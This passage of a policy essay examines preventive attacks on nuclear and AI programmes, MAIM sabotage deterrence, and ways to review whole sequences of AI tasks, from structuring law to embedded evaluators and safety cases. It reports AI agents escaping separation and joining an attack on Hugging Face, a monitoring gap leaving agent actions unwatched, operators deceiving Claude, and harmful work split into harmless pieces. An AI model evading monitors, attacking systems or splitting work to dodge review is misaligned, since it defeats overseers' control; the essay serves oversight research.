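Before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had already begun. Up to 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two in peacetime, Israel's raid on Osirak and its bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would cripple the country's nuclear programme.

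Governments have planned attacks on nuclear facilities much more often than they have carried them out, so a count of actual bombings understates how close several countries came to attacking. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and India called it off at the last minute. In 1994, American officials were prepared to risk a war with North Korea, but they avoided it through a deal that later collapsed.

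Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed both the attacks and the serious plans up to 2000. States were more likely to strike a country, or consider it, if they had been in violent conflict with it, if it was highly authoritarian, or if its foreign-policy interests conflicted with theirs. They found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers, who would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the judgments that went into the data.

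Individual cases look somewhat different. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because officials feared condemnation, and George W. Bush declined to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Israel bombed the same reactor a few months later, presumably because it felt more threatened than the United States did. Perhaps expected backlash matters mainly when the threat is moderate.

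This suggests that the national programme's visible sequence will usually survive, especially if its rivals are not recent enemies. But few of the historical programmes would have given their owners dominance over every other country. A nuclear bomb often only deters, as the American analysts expected of China's, so the past rate of attacks may understate the risk to a programme that would bring dominance.

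### Sabotage as deterrence

Some writers think that states can already stop one another's AI programmes in this way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

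Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not it succeeds, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers every country and one that keeps control can dominate the others. A threatened state could therefore disrupt the rival's AI training with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Since each state knows that the others can do this, none should dare to make an outright grab for dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the AI superpowers' strategic position.

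A defensive purpose would not exempt the national programme. One example given of a possible "superweapon" is an anti-missile system that removes an adversary's ability to strike back. The programme's goal of withstanding any attack looks very similar from outside.

A rival can more easily threaten to sabotage one enormous AI project than a sequence of smaller tasks. It can announce that it will disable any training run above a certain size, but no single task in the sequence looks like a bid for dominance. Without a recognisable threshold for sabotage, a developer can use salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They classify preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, but they classify defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival AI projects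 as "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries or solutions.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), assesses MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until missiles are on their way, and a missile attack is hard to miss, but one that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge from incomplete evidence how close the rival is.

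Much of that evidence is ambiguous. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and spies may learn how many chips it contains, but neither shows whether the researchers inside have just found a much better training method. A sequence leaves more evidence because it also involves factories, tests and thousands of orders to suppliers. A rival could probably estimate how much of the physical work remained, but would have much more trouble recognising the last design task.

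How leaders would react to this uncertainty is an open question. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out factors that could make AGI development lead to war. According to its abstract, reproduced in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The 28% calculation allows for both reactions, because the same incomplete evidence could leave one leader above the line and another below it.

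The danger also depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Commenting on the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet will leave them unprepared. A programme that advertises its defence as decisive, perhaps to secure its budget, also risks provoking a preventive attack if foreign governments believe the claim.

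*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself. A long, visible sequence would prolong the ambiguous period. It could make the race less frantic if rivals accept gradual change, but it would also give them more time to misread what they see.

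Not all of MAIM's critics think sabotage would fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea compelling, but prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI. A threat of sabotage can also create the first-strike advantage that Powell describes. If each side expects the other to disable its data centres, both have a reason to attack early or to hide their machines, which would leave each side with worse evidence about the other.

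Even a successful attack might achieve little more than the raid on Osirak. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but the planners can copy a trained model's files to another site in advance. A sequence is especially easy to resume. If a rival destroyed the main data centre after 2,000 of 3,000 tasks, the planners would still have the results and a list of the remaining tasks. The rival would have to attack repeatedly, destroy the factories as well, or strike before much of the work was finished.

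Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on getting safely through the transition to AGI rather than on winning or slowing the race. Their strategy would make AI systems harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The national programme could do much of this through bounded tasks, such as repairing vulnerable software and building spare communications links. A rival would have less to fear from each repair than from a defence that makes the rival's weapons useless. But enough repairs could eventually amount to such a defence, so the planners would have to decide how far to go.

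## Checking the sequence instead of the single task

If individually harmless repairs can add up to a defence that alarms a rival, somebody has to judge their combined effect as well as each repair. Bank regulators, export officials and officials who protect state secrets have dealt with similar problems for decades.

### Splitting a deposit

American banks must report large cash deposits to the government. The threshold is $10,000, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. Someone with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000.

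Congress made this an offence in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction with "one or more" financial institutions to evade the reports. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or the case was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

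The offence depends on why the depositor split the money, not where it came from. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 in takings every Friday has done nothing wrong, but someone who makes identical deposits to avoid a report has committed a crime. An investigator therefore needs the whole series and some evidence of its purpose. The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324* gives an example involving three banks, none of which would recognise the transaction as reportable. A prosecutor can count the deposits together, but only after somebody has collected the records.

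A neighbouring section of the code is easier to apply because the clerk only has to add up purchases. A bank that sells cashier's checks for $3,000 or more in cash must verify the buyer's identity, and it must count several purchases as one if they are made at about the same time.

There is little evidence of how well the structuring law works. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists four convictions in fiscal year 2026, though the count may not cover the whole year. So few convictions could mean that the law deters people, that prosecutors prefer other charges, or that most offenders go undetected.

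### Secrets made of harmless facts

Suppose the programme publishes a short notice whenever it finishes repairing a substation. Each notice is harmless on its own, but a complete collection reveals which substations are still vulnerable. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that qualifies for classification and that the separate items don't reveal.

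Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, where the calutron operators had worked, objects to this approach in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. He points out that an adversary who can obtain every item can also compile them, so marking the finished list secret protects very little. He prefers what classifiers call the keystone principle, which holds that if a compilation is secret, at least one of its items must be secret too. When a compilation of public facts reveals a secret, somebody probably released an item earlier that they should have kept secret.

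Quist also argues that if each release does no damage, all the releases together must do none. But releases can interact, just as bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas when mixed. The keystone principle doesn't depend on this argument.

Reviewing a single item under this principle is demanding. Quist says the reviewer must assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information already released. A reviewer applying this standard to the programme's 3,000th result would have to know the other 2,999 and the published science.

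Quist describes a case in which a reporter asked the US Army for readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under Army regulations, a single unit's rating was unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. A district court ordered the release, partly because different people could have requested the ratings one at a time. An appeals court reversed that order in 1982. By then the Army had changed its regulations to classify each unit's rating, which is roughly what Quist would have advised from the start.

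Nobody can count the secrets that the compilation rule kept adversaries from assembling. As early as 1956, a Defense Department committee cited the classification of such compilations as an attempt to do the impossible.

### Controls that depend on the end use

Most export controls apply to a list of items. Catch-all controls cover items that aren't on the list if the buyer might use them for a forbidden purpose. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities have said that it may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters who know of such a use must report it, and the authorities decide whether to require a licence. American rules treat awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable as knowledge of it, and officials can infer that awareness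 if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

A catch-all control combines what the exporter knows about a part's capabilities with what the government may know about the real buyer. The Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for the Khan network apparently didn't know their purpose, so a duty to report what it knew would not have helped, but a warning from an intelligence service might have.

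It is hard to say how many weapons programmes these controls have slowed. Governments can count the licences they refuse, but not the orders nobody reported, and a buyer may find another supplier after one refuses. If the national programme used the same approach, its reviewers would judge a sensor design partly by the system it was going into. They would need the planner to tell them what that system was, or a way to find out for themselves.

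### Approving the purpose first

Some AI companies already monitor more than single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole trajectory (everything it does during a job), and then restored limited access. Besides asking whether an action is allowed, OpenAI now wants to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

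This monitoring currently covers only one model doing one task. In the national programme, it could show that a system was designing a sensor in a strange way, but not that the sensor was part of a plan to threaten a neighbour.

Reviewers could approve the purpose of a whole sequence of AI tasks before anyone orders the first one. The officials ordering the work would describe the defence they wanted and the uses they ruled out, and each later task would have to serve some part of that description. An order for long-range missile guidance would stand out, even if the design was safe to build. Medical ethics committees similarly approve a study's protocol before researchers enrol patients. This kind of review is still mostly a proposal for long sequences of AI tasks.

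People can lie about a purpose, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they told Claude they were testing defences. Reviewers would therefore have to keep comparing the stated purpose with what the programme was building. The approval would also need an expiry date, since the original purpose can disappear while the tasks stay the same, as happened at Los Alamos.

### The open agency model

Drexler has proposed an "open agency model" that divides proposing, assessing and carrying out a plan among separate AI systems. People give a goal to a varied set of models, which suggest many different plans. Other models, working independently, compare and criticise the plans, and people use these assessments to choose one. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors report back so that people can revise the plan.

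In the national programme, the officials would see the models' disagreements before choosing a strategy, and the system designing the sensor would have no part in that choice. Because one system has to pass its plan to another, the plan must be in a form that reviewers can at least try to read. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

He stresses that the model separates roles but does not limit ability. An extremely capable system could fill any role, including proposing strategies. The powerful search that worries Yudkowsky can therefore still take place, and safety depends on the critics and the people who listen to them. It also depends on keeping the systems apart, which OpenAI failed to do in the case METR reported in August 2026. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), that case involved roughly 1,200 agents, around 700 of which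 later took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Drexler also suggests that goals are easier to change in such an arrangement because people supply them as instructions. A commenter on *The open agency model* objects that corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The programme's contractors, for example, might keep finding reasons why the defence needed more tasks.

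People already use AI in this way for small jobs, such as comparing travel plans before booking. Using it this way for a national strategy is only a proposal. Drexler acknowledges that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve may require human coordination that is hard to arrange. davidad proposed a more mathematical version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but has since largely replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI. According to *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, his architecture required a comprehensive formal model of the world. The roadmap's plan was to start with much smaller tools for institutional decisions.

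### Sharing warnings between companies

One AI company may see only part of a harmful sequence, just as one bank may see only one of three deposits. American banks can share information about customers they suspect of money laundering, and a 2001 law protects them from lawsuits if they meet its conditions.

AI companies have a looser arrangement. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that catches a group like GTG-1002 can use such an arrangement to warn the others and share technical details it doesn't want to publish.

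To recognise a new plan that somebody has divided among several companies, a reviewer would have to link the accounts to the same person and read the requests together. That would give competitors or a central body access to a great deal of private work by people who had done nothing wrong.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to evaluate mainly models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm claims about their capabilities and safeguards or add evidence for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider the broader subject of companies' safety and security practices.

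On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside a laboratory. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give these evaluators the same access as employees.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and some need approval to publish.

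OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are brief, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices.

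An earlier trial gives some evidence that this kind of access is useful. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary.

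The trial tested how well OpenAI monitors its AI, not what people are using the AI to achieve. Without customer data, an evaluator inside Anthropic couldn't recognise a dangerous project that a customer had split into harmless requests. An evaluator of the national programme would need to read the officials' full task list and be free to question their strategy.

There are also doubts about the evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The companies' promise to work with outside auditors under the White House accord is voluntary, according to NPR's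 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Safety cases for a deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The same model could have a good safety case as a translator and a bad one as a power grid controller. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the deployment context partly determines whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

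OpenAI already prepares safety cases, and the four claims that Apollo plans to assess would fit into one. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Together they cover much more than a test score, including how the company trains and uses its models.

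A safety case for a whole sequence would need further claims about the finished results. For the national programme, the claims might be that no single government can switch on the defence and that no combination of completed designs makes a forbidden weapon easy to build. This kind of safety case is only a proposal, and its evidence would be harder to collect. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system and then to several agents introduces many more sources of variation.

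### Can the reviewer understand the plan?

A reviewer who judges the whole sequence may need to be as good a strategist as the planner. If the planner is an AI that outthinks everyone in the government, the review could become a formality.

Reviewers can make the job easier by checking a few conditions, such as shared control of the switch, instead of judging whether the strategy will work. They could reject any plan if they can't follow how it meets those conditions. This protects against the disasters they thought to list, even when the planner is cleverer than they are, but it may also rule out the only strategy that would have worked.

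Reviewers also need information and time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence. Reviewers with access can still lack time. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory. They would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. More evaluators would help, as would AI assistants that don't share the blind spots of the system under review.

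### Power in the reviewer's hands

Someone who sees the whole sequence knows more than almost anyone in the programme. They could sell the plan or demand favours in return for approval, and they would be an obvious target for foreign spies to recruit.

AI companies already fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion include having staff watch evaluators at work and stopping anyone from working inside two laboratories at once. METR also limits what its own people know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

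These rules probably reduce leaks, but they divide the reviewers' knowledge the way Groves divided his workers'. If half of a dangerous sequence is at Anthropic and the other half is at OpenAI, two evaluators could each see a harmless half and never be allowed to compare what they saw.

Limits on power don't have this drawback. The programme could let reviewers stop a task but not order one, so a corrupt reviewer couldn't redirect the whole sequence. Obama's order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and it lets people who hold the information challenge a decision before an impartial official or panel without retribution. A programme could give its engineers a similar right to challenge its reviewers. The reviewers would still know the secrets, so they would remain a target.

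### Honest work and scattered work

Honest research can look much like preparation for harm. Someone developing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as someone planning to misuse a virus, and most people who ask them are honest.

Suppose a company reviews a million projects, of which 100 are malicious. Its reviewers catch 99% of the malicious projects and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. They flag 99 malicious projects and 9,999 honest ones, so about 99% of the flagged projects are honest. If the company banned everyone behind a flagged project, it would do a lot of damage to legitimate research.

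A flag could instead trigger a second check. If that check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 98 malicious projects and 100 honest ones would still be flagged, and the company could ask those customers about their work. But the errors may not be independent, since whatever made a vaccine project look suspicious the first time may do so again. This objection is much weaker for the national programme, where reviewers have one sequence to study and can interview the people responsible for it.

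People can also split work among several providers and do some of it with open-weight models on their own computers. No company would then have a complete record, and even if the companies shared information, they would still miss the work done locally. That part will probably grow as open-weight models improve.

The structuring law applies to the person who splits the deposits, however many banks are involved. A law on AI misuse could likewise cover a whole project, but investigators would often discover the project too late to prevent the harm. Governments can also monitor physical steps. A centrifuge needs parts whichever model helped design it, and a country-wide defence needs factories and test sites. This monitoring is much less useful against an outcome that requires only software.
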